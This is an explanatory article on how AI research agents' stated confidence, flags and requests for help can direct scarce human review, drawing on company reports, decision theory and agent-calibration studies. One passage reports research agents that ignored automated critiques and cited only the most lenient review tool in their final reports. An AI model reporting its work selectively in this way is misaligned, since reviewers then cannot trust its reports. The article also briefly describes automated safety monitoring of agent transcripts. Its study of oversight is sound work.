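# Calibrated confidence and requests for help from AI research agents, and what they do for scarce human reviewers

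## Why human checking is the scarce step in AI-run research

An AI research agent is a language model that a researcher connects to tools, such as a code editor or a computing cluster, and gives a goal rather than a single question. The agent plans the steps, writes the code, runs the experiments and returns a result, such as a repaired program, a table of measurements or a draft proof. During 2026, the companies that build the leading models moved much of their own research to agents. A result that used to take a researcher an afternoon now takes some computing time, and several can arrive at once.

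Somebody still has to decide which of the agents' results to believe. If nobody catches a wrong result, a team can spend weeks building on it. Even a correct result is of little use if nobody trusts it, until a person or a test has confirmed it. Checking takes time from people who know the subject, and their number is limited, whereas a company can add agents as fast as it can pay for them. One proposed remedy is for agents to state accurately how likely they are to be right, mark doubtful results, hold back bad answers and ask for help at the right moments. People would still do the checking, but they could spend their time where it matters most.

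### What the AI companies report about their own research

*Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report from OpenAI, gives the most detailed figures. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of research tasks on their own when the tasks would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data), 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

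OpenAI warned that part of the rise in these rates may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, explains how the company arrived at an earlier set of rates. An AI classifier went through researchers' requests and judged whether the agent had succeeded, on tasks where it could determine the outcome. OpenAI then left out the cases that remained uncertain. Those are presumably the hardest to check, so the published rates cover the work that is easier to review.

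In the September data, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgment, software quality and the planning of experiments among the weaknesses in OpenAI's November findings, and adds that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. Infobae reported that some of OpenAI's researchers spoke of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone runs it at larger scale.

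A crashed job is easy to notice, but a person has to work through a plausible result to find out that it is wrong, and checking a correct result may take just as long. Shorter tasks would make this easier, but a team that wants high reliability has to make them very short. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculated from the companies' own data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Naam is sceptical of fast AI progress, and the OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments, though these raise it above the one the company reports. Giving an agent several hours of work still means accepting frequent failure and having someone look for it.

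Agents now produce more work than anyone has time to read. According to Infobae, by October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. At eight hours to the workday, one person had more than 45 hours of machine work to keep track of each day. Two thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest times.

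OpenAI said in September that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It said people still judge which results to pursue, among other tasks. Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part took. If checking takes a quarter of a project's hours, the project can run at most four times as fast, however much agents speed up the rest. The Decoder reported that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

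Anthropic published its own measurements in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the level below, in which Claude does large pieces of the work under close human direction. Claude did not work without a human in the loop in any area that Anthropic measured.

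About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and people can review very little of what they do. An automated system checks the agents' records after the fact and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person. *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, in Business Today, put the flagged share at one or two transcripts in a thousand, which implies that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that a person reads one in every one to two million. These monitors look for unsafe behaviour, so the figures don't measure how many wrong research results get through, but they do show that automated sorting determines which transcripts people read.

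### The same shortage in the natural sciences

Google DeepMind's essay *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the laboratory's researchers and engineers, describes this problem for science at large. Agents have made ideas and candidate solutions abundant and fairly cheap, but testing whether an idea is true remains slow and costly. According to the essay, this gap is widening in most disciplines.

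One case shows why testing is hard to do without. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He chose two candidates based on his reading of the literature and decades of experience. Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that generates and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In assays on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of the agent's three blocked the fibrosis. The agent did better than the expert, but only the assay could show which two of its three picks worked.

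Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads the Co-Scientist work, said that one invented claim on the tenth page of an output can invalidate all of it, and Google DeepMind added that finding such a claim can take a scientist with deep expertise. When an agent writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can confirm that every step follows. But much of mathematics cannot yet be put into formal language, and Thang Luong, who leads Google DeepMind's work on a proof-writing agent, expects "proof indigestion", with proofs arriving faster than mathematicians can review them.

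Luong's answer to the worry about human reviewers is automated verification, and machines already do some of the checking. There is evidence, though, that a machine's criticism can be sound and still go unused. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* covers an experiment by researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, who gave agents six days, a budget and the central question of an unpublished paper written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The people who had written the original papers graded the agents' versions as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had already run their drafts through automated reviews, which identified many of the faults that the human graders found later. The agents mostly failed to act on those reviews, and in their final reports they cited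 the most lenient of the review tools. Two papers make a small sample, but many of the faults had been identified before any person read the drafts, and that information did not reach the reader in a usable form.

Business Today noted that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Automated checks can reduce the amount of work people must review, but someone must still decide how far to trust those checks.

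### Terms

Several words in this field have an everyday meaning that is looser than the technical one.

- Calibration is the agreement between the confidence an agent states and how often it is right. Of the bug fixes to which a calibrated agent gives 80%, about 80% hold up.
- Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right results from wrong ones, whatever numbers it attaches to them. An agent that botched three experiments out of twenty and gave those three the lowest scores discriminates perfectly.
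- The base rate is the share of an agent's results that are right before any sorting. If 46 of 100 finished analyses are correct, it is 46%.
- Escalation is an agent's handing of a decision, question or result to a person (or a stronger model) instead of settling it alone, as when it finds two versions of a dataset and asks the researcher which one to use.
- A flag is a mark that an agent puts on a delivered result, or on part of one, to show that it may be wrong: for instance, a note that one row of a table rests on a run that crashed halfway.
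- Abstention means returning no answer because the agent does not trust the one it has. Asked to prove a lemma, it reports that it found no proof it would stand behind.
- Useful output is the number of correct and relevant results that a team can build on, per hour of human time. Six such findings from twelve hours of review make half a finding per hour.

People often confuse calibration with discrimination, which is how well scores separate right results from wrong ones, and the difference matters to a reviewer. An agent that is right 46% of the time and reports 46% confidence in every result is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the reviewer choose which results to check. An agent that gives every right result 95% and every wrong one 85% is badly calibrated, since none of the results at 85% is right, but a reviewer who starts with the lowest scores will find the errors first.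 This kind of miscalibration is also fairly easy to fix if the team has a record of past outcomes. The team can work out how often results at each score were right and relabel the scores accordingly, though this doesn't help when every result has the same score.

If a paper hedges every claim equally, the hedging doesn't help a reviewer tell which claims are more likely to be right, any more than a constant confidence score of 46% would. David Africa, a grader in the experiment with the NeurIPS questions, found the agents' writing "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point that he could not understand what they had done, according to R&D World.

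In the narrower field of predicting protein shapes, by contrast, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of each prediction. Biologists use these scores to decide when to trust the model and when to use another method. Google DeepMind presents this as the pattern to follow, but says that calibrating confidence across more open-ended scientific reasoning remains unsolved.

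### From an agent's estimate to a team's output

When one person directs many agents, that person's attention is the scarce resource. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies this point to agents generally, arguing that people oversee ordinary programs by giving commands but oversee agents by allocating attention. Stated confidence can improve that allocation only if four things happen in order.

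1. The agent estimates its chance of being right, and the estimate carries real information.
2. A rule turns the estimate into an action: deliver the result, flag it, ask a person, or withhold it.
3. A reviewer responds, by checking what the agent marked and spending less time on the rest.
4. The team's useful output changes as a consequence.

When reviewers have time to check only some results, accurate flags from the agents can help them find more errors. Suppose a team receives 100 finished tasks in a week, 54 of them wrong, and has time to check 25. If the reviewers pick at random, they can expect to find 13 or 14 errors. If the agents flag 50 results and 40 of those are wrong, reviewers who pick their 25 from the flagged results can expect to find about 20 errors in the same time.

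That gain disappears if the estimates are uninformative, because the flags then fall at random and the reviewers are back to finding 13 or 14 errors. It also disappears if the estimates are excellent but the rule flags all 100 results, or if the rule is sensible but the reviewers, tired of false alarms, keep choosing what to check as they always did. Even if all of this works, finding the 20 errors is useful only if the team would otherwise have built on them, and a team that is waiting for computing time or a free laboratory bench may get no more done with more efficient reviewers. OpenAI named compute as another limit on its research, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

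A broken link can also do harm. In the invented week, 14 wrong results carry no flag. Without flags, reviewers picking results at random would have come across three or four of them. Now they come across none, and if they take a missing flag to mean the work is sound, the team will build on all 14.

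## What a confidence estimate is worth in reviewer hours

When an agent delivers a result and states how likely it is to be right, the team can use the result as it stands, have someone review it, or throw it away. The stated probability is useful only if it leads the team to choose better among these options, and we can measure that improvement in hours with simple algebra.

### The review band

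Let q be the chance that the result is right. Using a right result gains the team V hours, and using a wrong one costs it L hours, mostly in work that somebody has to redo. A review costs c hours, and the simplest version of the calculation assumes that it always finds the truth. Each option then has an expected value:

- Using the result unreviewed yields qV − (1 − q)L.
- Reviewing it yields qV − c, because the team pays for the review either way and keeps the result only if it is right.
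- Discarding it yields 0.

Reviewing a result is better than discarding it when qV > c, that is, when q > c/V. Reviewing is better than using the result unreviewed when (1 − q)L, the expected loss from a wrong result, is greater than c, that is, when q < 1 − c/L. The review band is the range of confidence between c/V and 1 − c/L, where human review is better than both alternatives.

Suppose a right result is worth 10 hours, a wrong one wastes 40, and a review takes 2. The band then runs from 0.20 to 0.95. The table gives the expected value of each option, in hours, for results inside and outside the band.

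| Chance the result is right | Use unreviewed | Review | Discard | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −35.0 | −1.0 | 0 | Discard |
| 0.30 | −25.0 | 1.0 | 0 | Review |
| 0.73 | −3.5 | 5.3 | 0 | Review |
| 0.80 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0 | Review |
| 0.96 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0 | Use |

The upper edge is high because a review takes a twentieth of the time that a wrong result wastes. Even a result with a 90% chance of being right is worth reviewing, since one in ten such results would waste 40 hours of the team's time. Review helps most at 80%, where using the result and discarding it would be equally good choices without a review. Further from that point, a review is less likely to change what the team does.

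The value of c can be larger than the time a review takes. If reviewers are overbooked, perhaps because several agents are waiting for the same person, each review also delays other checks, and c should include that loss. With c at 4 hours, the band narrows to 0.40–0.90. The team now discards results at 30% confidence that it would have reviewed before, and uses results at 92% unchecked. At 8 hours the two edges meet at 0.80, and above 8 hours reviewing is never the best choice. A team with a fixed number of reviewer hours can raise c until the band holds only as many results as it has time to review.

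The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957) wrote about machines that read printed characters, and gave separate weights to misreadings, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine names no character. In 1970 he published the analysis behind what is now called Chow's rule. Under this rule, as described in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023), a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining.

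For a yes-or-no question where a mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs c, the rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) is that the classifier should abstain whenever the probability of "yes" lies between c and 1 − c. Setting V and L to 1 in the formulas above gives the same band. The review band is therefore Chow's rule for the question "Is this result right?", where a mistaken yes costs L and a mistaken no costs V. When L and V differ, the two edges of the band must be set separately, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an established method that finds both by minimising the total cost.

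An estimate can be quite wrong without doing harm if it falls on the same side of each edge as the true probability. The 2020 paper points out that with c at 0.2, Chow's rule gives the same decision whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. In the two-hour example, an agent that reports 0.50 for a result whose true chance is 0.70 does no harm, because the team reviews the result in either case.

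An error in the agent's stated confidence does damage when it moves a result across an edge of the range in which the team reviews results. Suppose the agent reports 0.96 and the true chance that the result is correct is 0.73. The team uses the result unreviewed and expects to gain 8 hours, but on average it loses 3.5. With a review it would have gained 5.3, so the overstatement leaves the team 8.8 hours worse off for each such result. Understatement usually wastes less time. If the agent reports 0.85 and the true chance is 0.98, the team spends two hours on a review it could have skipped and ends up 1.2 hours worse off on average. Understatement does more damage when it pushes a good result below the lower edge. If the agent reports 0.15 and the true chance is 0.70, the team discards the result and misses an average gain of 5 hours.

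Chow's derivation assumed that the probabilities are fully known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they usually aren't in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed separate thresholds for separate classes of data. A research team could likewise set separate thresholds for different types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs than at launching them, so a stated confidence of 0.96 may deserve more trust on one task than on the other.

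### Spending a fixed number of reviews

Many teams have limited hours for review. Suppose that 100 results arrive, the team has time to review 20, and it cannot use a result that nobody has reviewed. If 30 of the 100 are right, a team that picks at random can expect to confirm 6. If 60% of the 20 results with the highest confidence scores are right, the team can confirm 12 by reviewing those instead. A perfect ranking would let it confirm 20. At two hours a review, the three approaches yield 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50 confirmed results per hour.

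Now suppose that 95 of the 100 results are right and that the team uses whatever it does not review. Reviews are then useful for finding the 5 errors, each of which wastes 40 hours if missed. Random review finds about 1 error, which saves about 40 hours. The reviewing itself takes 40 hours, so the team gains nothing. A perfect ranking finds all 5 errors and saves 200 hours with the same amount of reviewing.

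The team whose unreviewed results go to waste should start with the results most likely to be right, while the team whose unreviewed results go into use should start with those most likely to be wrong. If the team with 30 right results started with the ones the agent was least sure of, it would spend nearly all of its reviews confirming that bad results are bad.

Work on hard open problems often has a low base rate of correct results, which is the setting of *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a verifier, a model or program that checks each candidate result before a person sees it, to reject as many invalid candidates as possible while keeping the share of valid ones it rejects under a set limit. Suppose a verifier removes 50 of the 70 wrong results in the example, along with 3 of the 30 right ones. Of the 47 that remain, 27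 are right, so 20 random reviews would confirm 11 or 12, almost twice as many as before.

Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, proposes possible errors in a solution and then tests each one several times. They report that it found errors in published papers, which the original authors confirmed, and that it helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, which links number theory to other areas of mathematics. Experts confirmed those results too. These cases show that the method can find real errors and solutions, but how many expert hours it saves depends on how many bad candidates it removes at a given loss of good ones.

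Reviewers can also divide their time within a single result. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) splits the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, including originality, clarity and the rigour of the evidence. A language model assesses the aspects first, and the human reviewer then checks those where the model remains most uncertain. The model may be reliable on experimental design, for example, but uncertain whether the evidence supports the claims. A reviewer who reads only for the uncertain aspects spends less time on each paper, which lowers c and widens the band.

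### Why ranking needs discrimination and thresholds need calibration

To pick 20 results out of 100, a team only needs to know how they rank by confidence. If an agent's scores are all ten points too high, the same 20 still come out on top. When NIST, the US standards institute, tested character-recognition systems, it used only the order of each system's confidence scores to decide which readings to reject first, and then plotted the error rate against the share rejected. Franc and colleagues later proved that a score that ranks cases correctly by expected loss is enough to build the best selection rule, if someone sets the threshold separately.

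Calibration matters for setting the threshold. A team that uses every result scored above 0.95 without review needs to know that at least 95% of those results are right. The team can't learn this from the ranking alone, because an agent's top 20 results may all be wrong.

An agent that reports the base rate for everything, like the one that always reported 46%, is calibrated but doesn't help the team rank results. Suppose it reports 30% for each of 100 results, of which 30 are right. Every result falls inside the band of 0.20 to 0.95, so the rule sends all 100 to review, and the team picks its 20 at random and confirms about 6. The team can still use the 30% figure to decide whether the batch is worth reviewing, but it could do the same with the base rate, without asking the agent. For example, if c rises to 4 hours, the lower edge moves to 0.40 and the team should discard everything.

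Ranking results correctly by confidence is not enough when the team would use some unreviewed results and discard others. The most valuable reviews are then somewhere in the middle of the list, at a confidence of about 0.80 in the two-hour example, and the team needs calibrated confidence estimates to find that point.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) advises people to treat an AI system's confidence as uninformative and to focus their scarce attention where errors would do serious damage. A team following this advice would use the base rate as q for every result and sort by L. It doesn't need the agent's help for this, since L depends on what the team plans to build on the result. If a review takes two hours, a result whose failure would lose the team 400 hours is worth checking up to 99.5% confidence. If failure would lose only 4 hours, the threshold drops to 50%. Stated confidence is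 worth collecting only if it improves on this method.

### Coverage and the risk–coverage curve

Machine-learning researchers call the study of this trade-off selective classification. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out its two main measures. Coverage is the share of tasks on which the system returns an answer. Selective risk is the average loss on those answers, which in the simplest case is the share that are wrong. The risk–coverage curve, which the paper credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), plots one against the other.

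Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk, although *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes exceptions. At full coverage, selective risk is the system's ordinary error rate. If the scores are uninformative, the risk-coverage curve is flat, because withholding half of the answers at random leaves the same error rate among the rest. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is smaller when the scores better separate right answers from wrong ones.

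*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured the trade-off between error rate and the share of images answered on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. The network classified about 93.5% of the images correctly. When it was allowed to withhold answers, its error rate was about 5% when it answered on 96% of the images, and about 1% when it answered on 79%.

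| Target error rate | Share of images answered | Error rate on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

The first few abstentions removed the most errors. Withholding 4 images in every 100 removed nearly 2 of the 6 or 7 errors, whereas going from 85 answers to 79 removed only about half an error. Chow explained why in 1970. At any threshold, the next case rejected is wrong with a probability equal to the threshold, and that probability falls as the system rejects more. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns. This helps a team with few reviewer hours, because the first hours catch the most errors, as long as the scores rank the errors first.

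A team can choose its place on the curve by fixing a maximum error rate and answering as often as that allows, or by fixing the coverage and minimizing the error rate. Chow's rule instead requires a penalty for each abstention. Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same strategy, in which the system accepts a case when its expected loss is below a threshold and rejects it when the loss is above. A team that cannot put a value on V, L and c can therefore still arrive at a sensible rule by stating how many reviewer hours it has or what error rate it can tolerate.

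Confidence scores may miss the uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar tasks. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, in which a model lacks the information to recover the right answer, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in its training data. Research produces many novel cases. A separate filter can reject unfamiliar tasks before the system attempts them, which also saves computing time. Because the filter runs before the agent answers, however, it cannot catch wrong answers on familiar tasks.

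### Random checks of confident results

A team that follows the band never reviews a result with a stated chance above 0.95, so it never learns how many of those results are wrong. Overconfidence does the most damage among these results. The team needs to review some of them at random, even though each one falls outside the band.

If a share b of the confident results is wrong, the chance that 60 random checks find no error is (1 − b)^60. For b = 0.05, that is a little under 5%, so a team that finds no error in 60 checks can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. By the rule of three, the bound after n checks without an error is roughly 3/n. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact calculation, which gives 4.9% here and also works when the checks find errors. A single error in the 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

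Sixty reviews take 120 hours, but the net loss is much smaller if the agent's confidence is accurate. A result at 0.96 yields an average of 7.6 hours with review and 8.0 without, so the team loses 0.4 hours per check, or 24 hours for all 60. Checks reveal severe overconfidence quickly. If only 73% of these results are actually correct, ten random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one error. Slight overconfidence takes far longer to detect, because a team needs about 300 checks without an error to bound the error rate at 1%.

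Industrial inspectors face the same problem with batches of products. *The Problem of Testing for the Fraction of Defectives* weighs the cost of testing against the risks of accepting a bad product and rejecting a good one. It also covers sequential tests, in which the inspector decides after each item whether to continue testing. A research team could likewise stop checking early if the first few checks go badly.

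Geifman and El-Yaniv used the bound to choose the threshold. Their algorithm sorts past cases by confidence and searches for a threshold above which the bound on the error rate meets the target. They had about 5,000 labelled images, whereas a research team might have a few dozen reviewed results, enough for only a rough threshold. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, so a team that gives its agent a new kind of task or replaces the underlying model has to collect new reviewed results and set the threshold again.

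### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers miss errors. If a reviewer catches a share s of the wrong results, a review is worth qV − (1 − q)(1 − s)L − c. When s is 80%, the band in the two-hour example shrinks from 0.20–0.95 to 0.56–0.94. The lower edge moves much more than the upper because many low-confidence results are wrong, and each one the reviewer misses loses the team 40 hours. Reviewing a result at 0.40 was worth 2 hours with a perfect reviewer but is worth −2.8 with this one, so the team would do better to discard the result without review. If the reviewer also rejects one right result in ten, the band narrows further, to 0.59–0.91.

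So a team should know how good its reviews are before it decides which results to send for review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the number of reviews doesn't show how thorough they were or how many defects escaped. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites evidence that unstructured human review of a stronger system's work makes the outcome worse.

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for abstaining, however accurate the person who takes over is. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces that fixed penalty with one that depends on whether the expert is right. Under its rule, the system hands over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. If the expert has a 70% chance of being right, the model should hand over a case where its own chance is 60% and keep one where its chance is 90%. The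 formula can also include a penalty for using the expert's time. The rule requires estimates of both the model's and the expert's chances of being right, and the expert may know things that the model does not.

Mozannar and Sontag also showed that training the model first and adding the handover rule afterwards can make a team perform much worse. In their constructed example, the data contain two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model that tries to handle both groups does badly on both. If the model learns only the smaller group and the expert takes the rest, the pair does as well as possible. For research agents, this would mean training mainly on the work that reviewers check badly, even if the agent's average success rate falls. That is an extrapolation, as they tested their method on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, and simulated some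 of the experts. Their experts also gave their own answers, whereas a research reviewer usually judges a finished result.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) extends the approach to cases with several experts. Its system chooses both who should handle a case and what information that person should receive, and it counts a fee for each. The paper shows that training these two choices with separate objectives can lead to the wrong policy. The equivalent for a research team would be to decide at the same time which colleague should check a result and whether to include the run's logs, which may be worth reading only for someone who understands them.

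### When to review during a long job

A reviewer can also step in before a job is finished. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when a person with a fixed number of reviews should use them. Their model divides a job into stages, and the agent's expected error grows with each stage since the last review because the agent knows only part of what the person wants. At each review the person reads everything written so far, and the agent corrects it before continuing.

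If reviews took no effort, the best schedule would space them almost evenly. When longer drafts take more effort to review, the gaps between reviews in the best schedule never shrink as the job goes on, so more of the reviews fall near the start. Luo and Ding call this the nonuniformity principle. If the effort rises steeply enough with length, all the reviews should come at the very beginning. Three reviews, for example, would come after stages 1, 2 and 3.

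For a job of ten stages and three reviews, their algorithm places the reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 when feedback removes most of the error and reading takes fairly little time. When feedback is weaker and reading takes longer, it places them after stages 1, 3 and 6. The argument for early reviews assumes that the reviewer rereads the whole draft each time. If the reviewer read only the new material, total reading would depend only on when the last review took place, and even spacing up to that review would again be best.

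Luo and Ding tested five schedules of three reviews on two tasks. Language models played the agent, the human reviewer and the judge, so the experiments did not measure human time or judgement. In the first task, the agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 conference papers. Quality was 3.9 out of 10 without review and between 4.9 and 5.1 with review. The quality differences among the five schedules were within statistical noise, so the schedules differed only in how much the reviewer had to read. The reviewer read about 1,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) when reviewing late and about 500 when reviewing after stages 1, 2 and 3.

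In the second task, which involved ten web pages, reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.7 and evenly spread reviews scored 7.6, again too small a difference to separate them. Late reviews scored 6.6. These results support reviewing early over reviewing late, but they hardly test the principle, because four of the five schedules, including the one labelled "uniform", have gaps that never shrink, and only the late schedule breaks it. The schedules also ignore the agent's confidence. Luo and Ding leave to future work tests on scientific research and a version in which the number of reviews changes during the job.

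## How well agents can tell when they have failed

The review band turns a probability into a decision, so a team first needs a probability from its agent. There are four common ways to get one.

The easiest way to get an agent's confidence is to ask for it. The instructions tell the agent to finish with a number, such as the chance out of 100 that its bug fix works. This adds a few words of output and works with any commercial model. But the number is generated text, and a model can write "90" without having been right nine times out of ten on similar work.

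A team can also run the agent several times and count how often the attempts agree. If eight attempts out of ten give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 80%. A variant called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing in different words. Ten attempts use ten times as much compute, which is manageable for a short question but a lot for a task that takes the agent four hours. Agreement is also hard to define when the result is a program, because two correct programs can look different.

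A third source is the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one, and a program can combine the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a score for the whole answer. However, Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most commercial services don't show customers these probabilities.

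Finally, a second agent, either a fresh session of the same model or a different model, can review the finished work and give a verdict or a probability. A review takes more work than answering a question, since the reviewer has to open files and follow the logic. Developers can also train a model to give better estimates, which the next section covers.

### Measuring a confidence score

Suppose an agent delivers ten results. It states 90% confidence in six of them, and three of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other four, and one of those is right. Its average stated confidence is 78%, but only 40% of the results are right, so it is overconfident by 38 percentage points.

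To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort the results into bins of similar confidence and take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that is right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of results:

ECE = Σ (results in bin / all results) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

The two bins have gaps of 0.40 and 0.35, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.38. A perfectly calibrated agent has an ECE of 0.

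The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong result at 90% adds 0.81 to the sum, while a right one adds only 0.01. The ten results average 0.37. Giving every result the base rate r of right results would score r(1 − r), which is 0.24 here. An agent that scores worse than this gives its team less accurate probabilities than the team could get from its own past record.

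AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right result has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The four right and six wrong results make 24 pairs. The right result scores higher in 9 pairs, ties in 12 and scores lower in 3, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/24, or 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

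The table shows the results when the team relabels the scores to match the record, and when it ignores the scores and uses the base rate.

| Score given to the ten results | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 90% and 60% | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Relabelled: 50% and 25% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |
| Base rate for all: 40% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.500 |

Relabelling brings the ECE to 0 but barely beats the base rate on the Brier score, because the original scores separated right from wrong results only weakly. A low ECE alone therefore means little. When *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares methods, it does not credit any of them for having the lowest ECE, because a method can get close to zero by making all its scores nearly the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a calibration gap, a Brier-type score and a ranking measure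 together, and comparing them with a simple baseline.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a real case much like the invented one. The older model GPT-4.1 got 53% of its 554 placement decisions right, while its token probabilities averaged 97%. Rescaling those probabilities cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.63. Asking the model for its belief gave an average of 55%, with about the same AUROC.

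The best way to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct depends on the model. In the main comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, agreement among ten attempts had an AUROC of 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.77 for stated confidence. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence did slightly better than agreement (0.90 versus 0.87) and was also better calibrated. If stated confidence does as well in newer models, a team may not need ten runs.

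### Estimates on a hundred software tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether agents can predict their own success on longer work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real changes to software projects. The average change covers 107 lines in about four files, and automated tests decide whether it works.

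A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the code but not run or change anything. Before the work, it saw the task description and the existing code, and after the work it also saw the proposed fix. In another version of the test after the work, the agent had instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
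|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Best Brier score of the three estimates | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
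| Brier score of the base rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Every estimate was far too high, and none beat the base rate on the Brier score. Using GPT-5.2-Codex's overall success rate of about a third as the probability for every such task was more accurate than asking the agent about each one.

The agents' errors were mostly overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. After attempting a task, Gemini 3 Pro almost always estimated its chance of success at close to 100%, whether it had succeeded or failed.

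Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after it, even though the agent had less information beforehand. The differences are small and very uncertain. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The pattern held for all three models, but each had only 22 to 35 successes, so it could still be chance.

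Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished fix leads a reviewing agent to judge how plausible the code looks instead of how hard the task is. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, that it might not know the exact name of the setting without looking it up elsewhere. After seeing a tidy fix, the reviewing agent put the chance at 82%, but the fix failed.

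### Doubt during the work

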